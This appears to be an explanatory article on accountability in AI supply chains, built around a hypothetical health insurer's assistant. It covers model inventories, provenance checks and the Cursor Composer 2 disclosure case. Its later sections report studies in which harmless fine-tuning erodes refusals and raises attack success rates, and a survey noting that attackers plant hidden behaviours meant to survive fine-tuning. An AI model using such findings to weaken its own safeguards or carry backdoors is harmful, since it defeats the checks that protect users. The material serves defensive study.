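# Accountability for models, fine-tunes, adapters and safety classifiers in AI supply chains

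## How an application comes to depend on models it did not build

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that contribute models, data, computing power and services to an AI application. Most companies that release an AI application did not train the model inside it. Training a capable language model takes data, hardware and staff that few firms have, so the rest adapt an existing model or pay to use one over the internet. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls an organisation upstream if it supplies something that materially enables another's AI work, and calls the recipient downstream. A firm can be both at once, in different dealings. The paper used software to search more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. This is surely an undercount, since private deals do not appear in public documents.

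### The parts

A *base model* is a trained model used as the starting point for other models. It consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. Some developers publish the weights. Anyone can then download such an *open-weight* model, and the developer cannot recall or repair the copies.

A company that trains a base model further on new data, say a large set of billing questions with good answers, gets a *fine-tune*. An *adapter* has a similar effect with far fewer numbers. In the usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer freezes the existing weights and trains two thin matrices, U and V, for each weight matrix W that needs changing. The running model then uses

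$$W' = W + sUV$$

where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16 (U has 16 columns and V has 16 rows) the adapter stores 131,072 numbers for that matrix, less than 1% as many. Files this small pile up easily. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) relays figures from one serving system, LoRAServe: more than a thousand adapters for a single model in a single region, with the top five taking over 70% of the requests. The formula also contains a dependence that is easy to forget. UV is a correction to one particular W. Load the same adapter file on a slightly newer version of the base and the result is a different model, which nobody has tested.

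People also build fine-tunes on other fine-tunes. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. They found that over successive generations, model cards (developers' descriptions of their models) get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Models with two or more rounds of derivation still account for only 7% of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

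A *safety classifier* is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that scores requests or outputs and can block or reroute them. The AI developer Anthropic runs several. When one flags a biology request to Anthropic's model Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable *fallback model*, Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 has its own checks, which cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger one with text he never typed. When a classifier declines a developer's request, the developer gets a normal response marked as a refusal, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, so software that checks only for errors will miss it.

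Most customers use models like these through a *hosted model service*. The provider runs the model on its own machines and keeps the weights there. The customer sends text through a programming interface (API) and gets text back.

### A health insurer's assistant

A hypothetical health insurer wants an assistant to answer members' questions about cover and bills. Lab A publishes an open-weight base model. Vendor B downloads it, trains it on medical billing questions and licenses the resulting fine-tune. The insurer runs B's fine-tune on rented servers, with an adapter that its own staff trained on its plan rules. It also calls Vendor C's safety classifier over the internet and keeps Provider D's hosted model as a backup.

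A member asks whether her plan covers the knee scan her doctor ordered, and whether she needs approval first. The insurer's software adds standing instructions, her plan document and her recent claims to the question, then sends everything to C's classifier. If the classifier passes the request, it goes to the main model, whose weights are the sum of lab A's original weights, vendor B's changes and the insurer's adapter. The main model drafts an answer, which the classifier scores before the member reads it. If the classifier flags the request or the insurer's servers fail, the software sends the request to D's model instead. The member sees a single chat window and can't tell which model answered.

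| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Its training data and test results; almost nothing about who uses the downloads | The next release, but no copy already out |
| Vendor B | Lab A's weights and documentation; its own billing data; none of the members' conversations | The fine-tune, and the version of the base it starts from |
| Insurer | Every conversation; its plan rules; the weights on the main path, but not the data behind A's or B's work | The adapter, the instructions, the routing and the choice of suppliers |
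| Vendor C | The texts that the insurer sends for checking; its own model | The classifier, at any time |
| Provider D | The requests that reach the backup; its own model | The hosted model and its safeguards, or whether to offer it at all |
| Member | The answer | Nothing, though she can complain |

The insurer sees more than anyone else in the chain, but it cannot repair C's or D's models, and it can only train over any flaws in A's and B's.

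### Whose part, who explains, who pays

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the member that her scan needs no prior approval. She has the scan, the insurer refuses the claim, and she owes $1,900.

*Causal responsibility* lies with whoever supplied the part that produced the wrong answer. This is a question of fact, and usually more than one part contributed. Suppose vendor B's billing examples came mostly from plans that never require approval for scans, and the fine-tune learned to answer that no approval is needed. The insurer's adapter should have corrected that error, and the right rule was in the plan document.

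*Accountability* is the duty to explain what happened and put it right. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, use a definition by the scholar Mark Bovens: an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose consequences. The forum differs for each organisation in the supply chain. The insurer answers to the member and to its regulator, Vendor B answers to the insurer if their contract provides for it, and Lab A may well answer to nobody. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, prefer to treat accountability as a mechanism for holding organisations to account, though they note that some writers, mostly technical ones, treat it as a virtue that engineers can build into a system. The insurer's case supports their view, because no property of the model's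 weights would get the member an explanation.

*Liability* is the legal duty to pay, and it depends on statute, case law and any contract terms that validly shift that duty from one party to another.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) separates four responses to a harm: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Responsibility for these can fall to different parties, and satisfying one does not satisfy the others. If B retrains the fine-tune, the member still owes $1,900. The insurer can pay that bill, but this does not stop the fine-tune from giving the next person the wrong answer.

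### How responsibility gets lost

This difficulty has long been called the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to attribute it to any of them. Cobbe and colleagues argue that supply chains make this worse because the contributors now belong to separate organisations, each of which controls its own component. Typically nobody controls the whole chain, and the parties may not know of one another. The parties can change from one request to the next (the member's question might go to the main model at noon and to provider D ten minutes later). An application also inherits defects, such as bias, from a service it relies on, and its developer may notice only some odd behaviour, without being able to tell where the problem arose.

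Cobbe and colleagues' best-known idea is the *accountability horizon*, the point in the chain beyond which an actor cannot see. An organisation knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but it may know nothing about anyone further along the chain. Even inside the horizon its knowledge is incomplete, since providers don't know how customers use the model and customers don't know how the provider trained and tested it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong approach for these systems, because assessing risk takes knowledge of both production and use, and in many cases no one has both.

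That claim goes too far for at least part of the insurer's chain. The paper's argument is conceptual and concerns hosted services, whose customers have no direct access to the model. The insurer holds the weights on its main path and can run thousands of its own approval questions through them before any member does. This will reveal that the scan answer is wrong, though not what B trained on. For C's classifier and D's model, which can change from one day to the next, the horizon is much more like the one the paper describes. Lab A can see even less, because it can't trace even the first step downstream when a stranger downloads its model.

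Even people who see a possible harm often consider it someone else's job to address. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers and other practitioners from companies, universities and open-source projects. Participants readily acknowledged harms but nearly always said that people elsewhere in the chain should deal with them. One who worked far upstream compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, when some of the pipe ends up as gun barrels. An engineer who assembled machine-translation demos from open-source parts did not take full responsibility for the framework, because he had not built it, or for biased translations, because "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Further down the chain, a technical lead whose company built virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad to have programme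 managers between himself and the users.

Widder and Nafus blame modularity, the habit of building software from self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand how anyone else's parts work inside. Their study is good evidence of how engineers reason but poor evidence of how common that reasoning is, because the sample is small, came partly through the researchers' contacts, and consisted of participants who all, except one, identified as men. It also includes exceptions. One participant's company dropped a customer after press reports of unethical use, and one team quietly neglected a project to track garment workers until the client left. In a later summary, *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, Widder (2023) lists some ways forward, the most modest of which is to spell out who has which task.

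The modular picture is also technically wrong about models. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares real modules to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined, and AI components to ingredients in a blended soup. Different combinations of upstream choices could have produced the same final model, so nobody can infer its ancestry from its behaviour. In the insurer's case, an engineer could subtract the adapter's weights exactly, but its effect on behaviour is harder to separate because it depends on the model underneath. Components can also interact in hidden ways. If B's billing data overlapped with lab A's training data, the fine-tune might be overconfident on just those cases, and the insurer would have no reason to check for it.

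Some of the loss is deliberate, or at least convenient. Cobbe and colleagues describe service terms that let providers change or withdraw a product at will and disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use it. From a literature review and 27 separate expert interviews, Nguyen and colleagues found that people can deflect blame at every boundary between organisations. One machine-learning engineer imagined developers saying "I am just using someone else's component". They also describe people who are formally responsible but have no authority to intervene. An insurer's product manager would be in that position if they signed off the assistant but could not get vendor C to adjust its classifier. Nguyen and colleagues think accountability is unachievable in some configurations until the configuration itself changes. The insurer's chain doesn't look like one of those, because an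 identifiable company released the assistant and can answer for it.

### Who is placed to fix what

How much gets lost depends on the kind of chain. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, sorts seven configurations from earlier work by Engler and Renda into three groups.

- **In-house.** A company uses its own staff, software and data. It has the most control, and responsibility is clear.
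- **Through an API.** The developer can restrict and even monitor use, and only the developer can alter the model. The customer may lack the expertise to manage the risks.
- **Built or fine-tuned for a customer.** Control moves to the customer by degrees. A developer that hands over the model itself, or only the code to train one, knows less about the result than a developer that keeps the model and trains it on the customer's data.

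The insurer most closely matches a configuration in Brown's API group, in which a company buys components from several others and integrates them. Brown warns that such a company may understand its components only at a high level. But the insurer's components don't all fit this configuration, since the adapter was built in-house, C and D are API suppliers, and lab A passed its model to someone it had no contact with. Brown concedes that real products sit in several overlapping chains, so the categories fit individual components better than whole applications.

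People disagree about whether upstream or downstream parties should bear the burden of accountability. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, collected public comments on the question, and its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) presents good reasons on both sides. Upstream developers make the critical early decisions and know things about the model that others don't. A defect in a base model reaches everything built on it, and Hopkins and colleagues point out that a downstream party may be unable to undo an upstream change. In an open letter that Brown discusses, European civil society groups argued that pushing every duty downstream would make systems less safe, because smaller companies lack the skills and access to act.

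On the other hand, harm depends on how a model is used. A model that makes mistakes about prior approval does no harm in a recipe app. Downstream parties can add or remove a danger by fine-tuning, and they use models in ways the developer never intended. Lab A could not have tested its model against this insurer's approval rules, because it did not know the insurer existed.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that no single party should bear all the responsibility, since none knows all the risks. A supplier may keep a risk confidential or be unaware of it, and some risks arise only when components are combined. They would keep the regulated user (here the insurer) primarily responsible and hold the others responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. That seems right, and the two camps are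 less opposed than they sound, because the argument for upstream responsibility is mostly about who can repair a defect, while the argument for downstream responsibility is mostly about who can notice it. The insurer would have found the scan error with a few dozen test questions, and vendor B was the party that could remove it at its source. For that to happen, suppliers have to pass intended uses and known limits down the chain, and users have to report actual failures back up it, as NTIA recommends.

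### The order of the work

For an integrator like the insurer, the work has a natural order. It first lists its application's components, ideally in a machine-readable AI bill of materials, because it can't test a component it has forgotten it uses. It then tests them, alone and together. Before any dispute arises, it divides the duties with its suppliers, including the legal roles that regulation assigns to each of them. After release it controls changes, since vendor C and provider D can alter their models at any time, and the insurer must decide whether to adopt each new version from lab A or vendor B. When something goes wrong it investigates, and how much it can find out depends on which versions and logs it kept. Compensation comes last because who finally bears the cost depends on the contracts and the investigation's findings, although the insurer can settle the member's bill the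 same day and dispute the cost with vendor B afterwards.

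## Listing the model components and checking where they came from

If lab A announces a defect in its base model, the insurer needs to know which of its systems use that model, and which version each one uses. A list of approved suppliers isn't enough, because it would include vendor B without linking B's fine-tune to lab A.

### Building the inventory

The insurer's engineers start with the systems that are running, because purchase records miss open-weight models, which staff can download for free, and adapters that staff trained themselves. The engineers list every model they find in each application's configuration, the model files on each server and the outbound calls to model services.

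Each version of a model gets its own entry. For a model on its own servers, the insurer identifies the version by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. It never receives the file of a hosted model, so its engineers instead record the exact name their software requests. They also note whether that name is a *snapshot*, which the supplier ties to one dated version, or an *alias*, which the supplier can point at a newer version at any time. The engineers can't tell which version an alias refers to, so they can only record the dates on which they tested it.

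The engineers then link each application release to the components it loads, and each model to the model it came from. To answer the question about lab A's model, they start at its entry and follow the links to B's fine-tune, then the insurer's adapter, then the assistant. If the insurer's fraud team also runs B's fine-tune, the same search finds that use, even if nobody on the team has heard of lab A.

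The inventory should also record what the organisation doesn't know. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, recommends listing these "known unknowns" explicitly, such as a model that unknown parties have modified. The insurer, for example, doesn't know which model vendor C started from when it trained its classifier, so the classifier might also descend from lab A's model. A search that returned only confirmed matches would omit C's classifier without showing that its origin is unknown. A better search would return three lists: systems that use lab A's model, systems that don't, and systems the insurer needs to ask the supplier about.

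The insurer's release software should write a new record with every version it ships, and the insurer should keep the old records. A member may complain in March about an answer she got in November, and the adapter may have changed four times by then.

### The G7's minimum elements

A machine-readable inventory of this kind is called an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), after the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a piece of software. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, in which the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies cooperate, published its first guidance on what an AIBOM should contain. The elements it lists are additions to those of an ordinary SBOM, since an AI system is also software. They fall into seven clusters.

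| Cluster | Fields | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself: its author, date, format and digital signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole application, its components and the data flowing between them |
| Models | 13 | The identity, origin, training, limits and licence of each model |
| Datasets properties | 10 | The identity, source, sensitivity and licence of each dataset |
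| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system runs on |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security and operational measurements |

That makes 50 fields, although Friedman and Leiserson count 48. Seven of the model fields identify the model: name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, hash value and hash algorithm. The producer field can hold several names, so an entry for B's fine-tune could list both lab A and vendor B. An author without access to the model file should mark the hash as unknown, and customers will have to do that for nearly every hosted model.

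The Working Group puts a model's lineage, meaning the model or models it came from, in the "model description" field, together with capabilities and known limitations. If B fills that field with prose, a person can read it but a search can't reliably trace the lineage. The metadata cluster has a better place for it, a dependency element that can record one component as largely derived from another. An integrator that wants its search to work should ask suppliers to record the parent model and its hash there.

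The Working Group calls the elements "not mandatory" and says they create no requirements, standards or legislation, though some countries may require some of the same information by law. It also expects to revise them, and ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, repeated this when it announced the guidance on 13 May in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

Friedman and Leiserson object that a voluntary list can hardly set a baseline. They compare it with the minimum elements for ordinary software that the US government published in 2021, which did set one and were developed through an open process with industry. They also complain that fields such as "security controls" are open-ended. They are surely right about this, since two suppliers could fill in that field honestly and still give answers that nobody can compare. An integrator can partly solve this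 by contract. The insurer needs perhaps six of the 50 items to run its search (identifier, version, hash, producer, parent and licence), and it can insist on those.

### Two formats and a short record

Most organisations exchange bills of materials in one of two open formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. Both can now describe models, in somewhat different ways.

CycloneDX treats each model as a component of the type "machine-learning-model". A fine-tune's entry can list its base model as an ancestor, in a section called the pedigree. Adapters have no type of their own, so they get this type too, and the author uses the dependency list to show which model each one needs. A safety classifier that the insurer ran itself would also have this type, but one that it calls over the internet, like vendor C's, goes into a separate list of services.

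From version 3.0, SPDX describes every model as an "AI package" and records lineage in separate statements, each connecting two packages. The fine-tune is a *descendant of* the base model, and the adapter *depends on* the fine-tune. The insurer can therefore add a parent that it discovers later without changing the entry that B supplied.

Neither format has a predefined label for "adapter" or "safety classifier". Friedman and Leiserson suggest a "model role" field that would distinguish base models, fine-tunes and adapters, but they consider it not mature enough to require broadly. Until that changes, an integrator has to choose its own labels and use them consistently.

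Here is a record for the insurer's assistant, version 3.2, cut down to what the search needs. The names and hashes are invented.

| Component | Role | Version | Hash | Parent or dependency | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Base | Base model | 2.1 | 7c1e… | None declared | Lab A |
| B-Billing | Fine-tune | 5 | e09b… | A-Base 2.1, on B's word | Vendor B |
| Plan-Rules | Adapter | 14 | 41fa… | B-Billing 5, hash e09b… | Insurer |
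| C-Guard | Safety classifier, hosted | Alias "latest", tested 1 December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Vendor C |
| D-Large | Backup model, hosted | Snapshot of 15 September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Provider D |

The adapter's entry gives the fine-tune's hash as well as its name because an adapter adjusts one particular set of weights. Common adapter software stores the underlying model's name in the adapter's configuration file, which helps, but B could publish new weights under the same name. The record includes "on B's word" so that readers can see that the insurer hasn't yet checked B's claim about the parent.

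### How far the chain extends

The insurer's record covers only what its suppliers disclose. In a November 2026 study, Cen and colleagues tried to look further using public documents. They started from 36 large model providers and ran Google searches for each, month by month, from November 2022. A language model then extracted the relationships described in the news articles, press releases and company blogs that came up. The researchers checked 50 of these relationships by hand against the sources, confirming 45 in full and finding one with the wrong status. They could no longer check the other four. After they merged duplicate names and dropped organisations that rarely appeared, 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links remained.

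Indirect dependence is common in this network. ByteDance, for example, accesses OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Cen and colleagues counted most kinds of supply, from chips to finished models, and found 852 organisations within two steps downstream of OpenAI and 924 within two steps downstream of Anthropic.

The links are also very unevenly spread. Among 1,204 companies with links that concern models, the best-connected tenth account for 84.6% of the total. The researchers also computed the Herfindahl-Hirschman index,

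$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is company i's share of all the links. The inverse, 1/HHI, gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same result. It came to 27.6 for models and 18.4 for chips and computing power. For an integrator the practical worry is that two suppliers who look independent may depend on the same model. If provider D's model also descended from lab A's, one defect could hit both the insurer's main path and its backup.

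These figures deserve some suspicion. Searching for 36 companies by name is bound to make those 36 look central, as Cen and colleagues partly acknowledge, and 27.6 is close to 36. The figures are counts of links that somebody wrote about, so a small pilot project can weigh as much as a billion-dollar contract. Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising, but they report that 1/HHI rose too, which taken alone would mean the links were spreading out.

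The study maps organisations, so it can't show how often individual model files lack a declared parent. Developers on Hugging Face declare the parent themselves, and a blank field may mean that the developer trained the model from scratch or that nobody filled it in. Counting blanks therefore gives only an upper limit on the rate of missing lineage. Measuring the rate itself would require testing the weights of the models with blank fields against those of likely parents. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards get shorter and more automated with each generation, which suggests that the problem is worse in later generations, although few people download those models.

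### Checking the files

A supplier's description of its model can be wrong, and an attacker can replace the model file. The insurer has three checks for the models on its own servers, and each one tests something different.

The first is the file hash. A hash function turns a file into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single weight produces a different string. Vendor B publishes the hash of each file. The insurer downloads the files, computes the hashes itself and compares them with B's. If they match, it has the same bytes that B hashed. The insurer should check every file the model loads, including the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model), because a change to either can alter the answers. It should also repeat the check whenever a server loads the model, since someone could have changed the files after the download.

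A hash mismatch is harder to interpret. Engineers often store weights at lower precision to save memory, which changes the hash completely even though the model behaves almost as before. The insurer can tell that the file is different, but not how different it is.

If B publishes its hashes on the same site as the files, an attacker who takes over the site can replace both. Cryptographic signing lets the insurer detect this. B writes a list of its files and their hashes and signs the list with a private key that only B holds. The insurer checks the signature with B's public key, which it obtained separately, and then checks each file against the list. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for altered files.

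A valid signature proves that somebody with B's key approved these exact files. It doesn't prove that the model is safe, that B described its training honestly or that B had the right to use the parent. The signature is still valid if an employee signs the wrong build by mistake or a thief signs with a stolen key. An old version with a known defect also keeps its valid signature. Customers of a hosted model have no file to check, so tests for a changed service have to work from its answers. A bill of materials can also be correctly signed and still name a false parent. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's fields include a signature for the author of the bill of materials, but none of the 13 model fields holds a signature for the model.

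### Testing whether one model descends from another

A hash can't show which model a fine-tune was made from, because any further training changes the file. The insurer can compare the weights instead, since it has B's fine-tune and can download lab A's base model. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so the fine-tune's weights stay very similar to the corresponding weights in its base model. Corresponding weights hardly resemble each other in two models trained separately from random starting weights.

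A permutation test turns this into a measurement with a known error rate. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units. If someone reorders those units consistently, the model's outputs stay the same, so the order is an accident of the random numbers that training began with. A fine-tune inherits its parent's order, and an unrelated model has no reason to share it. The tester first computes a similarity score T between the two models with their units in the actual order. Then the tester shuffles the units of one model at random, computes the score again, and repeats this m times. The p-value is

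$$p = \frac{1 + k}{m + 1}$$

where k is the number of shuffles that score at least as high as T. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001. If the models are unrelated, the actual order is in effect one more random shuffle and will beat the other 999 by luck about once in 1,000 tests. A tester who accepts only that result therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. The rate applies to each comparison, though. Checking one suspect model against 500 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false match about 40% of the time, if the comparisons are independent.

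Testers have to measure the rate of missed relatives on pairs of models whose history they know, because it can't be calculated this way. The rate depends on what the developer did after copying the weights. Very heavy retraining weakens the similarity. A developer who wants to hide the parent can defeat a simple comparison by reordering the units, though a better test tries to match up the units first. If the developer trained a new model on another model's answers, no weights were copied and the test will find nothing. A positive result also doesn't show which model came from the other, or whether both are fine-tunes of a common parent. This hardly matters to the insurer, because lab A's model came out before B's fine-tune and the insurer only wants to confirm B's statement that it used A's model.

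### Composer 2, a product launched without naming its base

Customers of hosted models can't run any of these checks, so they have to rely on what the vendor discloses. In March 2026, Cursor, whose AI coding tool had more than a million daily users, launched a model called Composer 2. According to VentureBeat, the company promoted it as "frontier-level coding intelligence" and did not mention that it was built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

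A developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local proxy, a program that can read outgoing requests, and saw the model's internal name, which began with "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it again. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits the discovery to Moonshot employees instead. VentureBeat's account, which credits Fynn, seems more likely because it includes the method and the model name.

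Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection the same day. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog" and promised to name the base of the next model. Moonshot said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" in a statement on 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his software blog. The company explained that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

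It is less clear whether Cursor complied with the licence. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes the clause that Moonshot added for the earlier Kimi K2, which requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2" prominently in its user interface. Cursor had far fewer than 100 million users, but a company valued at $29.3 billion may well have passed the revenue threshold. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may at first have breached the licence. That is possible, but the agreement through Fireworks may have set other terms, and Moonshot did not complain publicly.

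The inventory should record the licence separately for each version, because terms can become stricter, as they did with Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. A company that sells access to models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months.

Even after Cursor named the base model, it was hard to tell how much that model had contributed to Composer 2. VentureBeat reported Robinson as saying that about a quarter of the total computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model. The Decoder reported a quarter of the *pretraining*, the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The difference is large because much of Cursor's work came after pretraining. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared candidate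 base models, chose Kimi K2.5, trained it further on a large body of mostly code and then applied reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to the full set of weights. Because this training changed the weights, a hash of Composer 2 would not have matched Kimi's. The proportion also matters for regulation, because the EU's rules for companies that modify models depend partly on how much computing power the modification takes.

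Cursor kept its promise by naming Kimi K2.5 as the base of its next model in the launch post, *Composer 2.5 is now live!* By then the base model's origin had also become a political issue. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models Its Own Coding Tool* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, told two US House committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

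On launch day, a careful customer could have recorded Composer 2 only as a Cursor model with an unknown parent. That record would still have been useful, because a customer with a rule against Chinese models would have known to ask Cursor about the parent. Everyone else depended on a stranger using a proxy to find the parent's name, which Cursor had failed to change.

### Whether inventories become paperwork

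An AIBOM could easily become a compliance document that nobody uses. Friedman and Leiserson want governments to require AIBOMs eventually, but they concede that the data do not "significantly improve customer supply chain security" by themselves and help only when someone uses them to respond to a new risk. Without an agreed minimum, companies may collect data of little use or put off the work altogether. Many of the largest developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the records for the most popular models will often be the least complete. A list of components also can't fully capture how a system behaves at a given moment.

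The memo proposes starting with a contract clause that obliges the supplier to keep track of its components and find out promptly whether a newly discovered problem affects them. The supplier could do this with an AIBOM or any other system that works. The payment card industry already has a similar requirement for an inventory of software components. Meanwhile, industry, government and researchers would agree on a minimum AIBOM, which public contracts would then require. The memo's model legislation allows 540 days for setting the minimum and another 180 for the contract rules.

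The memo acknowledges that the interim stage has a weakness, which is that the records stay with the supplier. The customer has to trust the supplier's word, backed by contract law and penalties for false claims to the government. A full AIBOM is easier to enforce because the customer can check that it exists and is well formed, and if the product doesn't match it, that alone may put the supplier in breach.

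This is a sensible way to create incentives, but Friedman and Leiserson offer no measurements of whether organisations with bills of materials respond faster or suffer less harm. They do offer evidence of uptake, such as a tracker that lists 88 standards and regulations involving SBOMs, but we would also see uptake if SBOMs were only paperwork. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

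An integrator can check whether its inventory works by running a drill. Twice a year, someone at the insurer picks a model, asks which systems use it and at which version, times the answer and compares it with what the servers are running. If the engineers have to search through code and ask around, the inventory is no longer of practical use. The drill will also turn up the same unknowns each time, including the parent model of vendor C's classifier. If C still refuses to name it, the insurer can at least make disclosure a condition of renewing the contract.

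## Testing what fine-tunes and adapters inherit, change and break

The insurer knows from its inventory which models its assistant contains, but not how they behave once combined. Lab A published safety results for its base model. Such results often don't hold for a fine-tune, even one like vendor B's, which was only meant to make the model better at billing questions. The size of the change is hard to predict.

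### What a fine-tune inherits

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so most of what the base model learned survives. If lab A trained its model on outdated Medicare rules, B's fine-tune will probably repeat them unless B's billing examples correct them. Biases from lab A's training data can also carry over.

Developers usually train a chat model to decline harmful requests before releasing it. A fine-tune inherits this refusal behaviour, or the lack of it. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three small models on healthcare, legal or financial data and then sent each one 200 harmful requests. Any reply without a recognisable refusal counted as an answer. TinyLlama 1B answered all 200 before fine-tuning and about 97% or more afterwards. Gemma-2 2B answered 1.5% before fine-tuning. Its refusals largely survived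 legal training, after which it answered 2.2%, but it answered 11.8% after healthcare training.

Fine-tunes can also inherit hidden flaws. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists persistence among attackers' usual aims, meaning that an attacker who plants a hidden behaviour in a model wants it to survive later fine-tuning. B could inherit such a behaviour from lab A's weights even if B's own data contained no bad examples.

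### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues gave the best-known early warning in 2023, when they found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if the training data are harmless and the developer means well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* that as few as 100 harmless examples can do severe damage. Screening such data for toxic text doesn't help much, because there is none to remove.

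Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked how a model's weights move during such training. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, and compared the movement of the weights with two reference directions, one obtained by training the model on harmful answers and the other by giving it extra safety training. The weights drifted steadily in the harmful direction and hardly moved in the safe one. A safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights were drifting fastest, then collapsed to below 1 after the drift had slowed. If this pattern is common, version 5 of B's fine-tune could pass a safety test comfortably and version 6, with slightly more training, could fail it badly.

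Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, measured the loss across more models. They fine-tuned five models on four harmless tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic and judging whether a film review is positive, with 9,000 examples per task. Then they sent the models harmful requests from three public test sets and had another model judge the replies. The *attack success rate* is the share of requests that got a harmful answer. The table also includes the rate after applying SafeGene, the repair method the paper proposes.

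| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| Average | 32.21% | 39.91% | 28.44% |

Three of what the paper calls five model families are Qwen models, and these account for most of the average increase. Attack success rates rose by 10 to 13 points for the Qwen models, 3.5 for Llama and about half a point for GLM. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the judge. When Wang, Kou and colleagues had a different judge score a sample of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the success rate was roughly 2% (56 of 2,400) before fine-tuning and 3% (80 of 2,400) after, instead of 32% and 43%. The rate rose under both judges, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the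 absolute rates.

The subject of the training also matters, but no one can yet predict how. In *ENCHTABLE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found unsafe answers to 80.2% of test queries after fine-tuning for code, 47.1% after mathematics and 8.3% after medicine. In Paramkusham's study, by contrast, healthcare did the most damage to Gemma's refusals. The average increase in unsafe answers was also much smaller in that study, at 3.3 percentage points for the two models that initially refused most harmful requests.

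The researchers made all of these fine-tunes themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested fine-tunes that other people had published on Hugging Face. It compared them with the instruction-trained versions of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, using 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. The eight Llama models scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the instruct version. But one of the eight is Llama-3.2-1B as it was before instruction training, which isn't a fine-tune of the instruct version and scored 17.5 points lower. The other seven lost a mean of 3.1 points and a median of about 2, though one lost 14 points and another gained 6. The Qwen fine-tunes had no average safety loss, but they refused more harmless requests.

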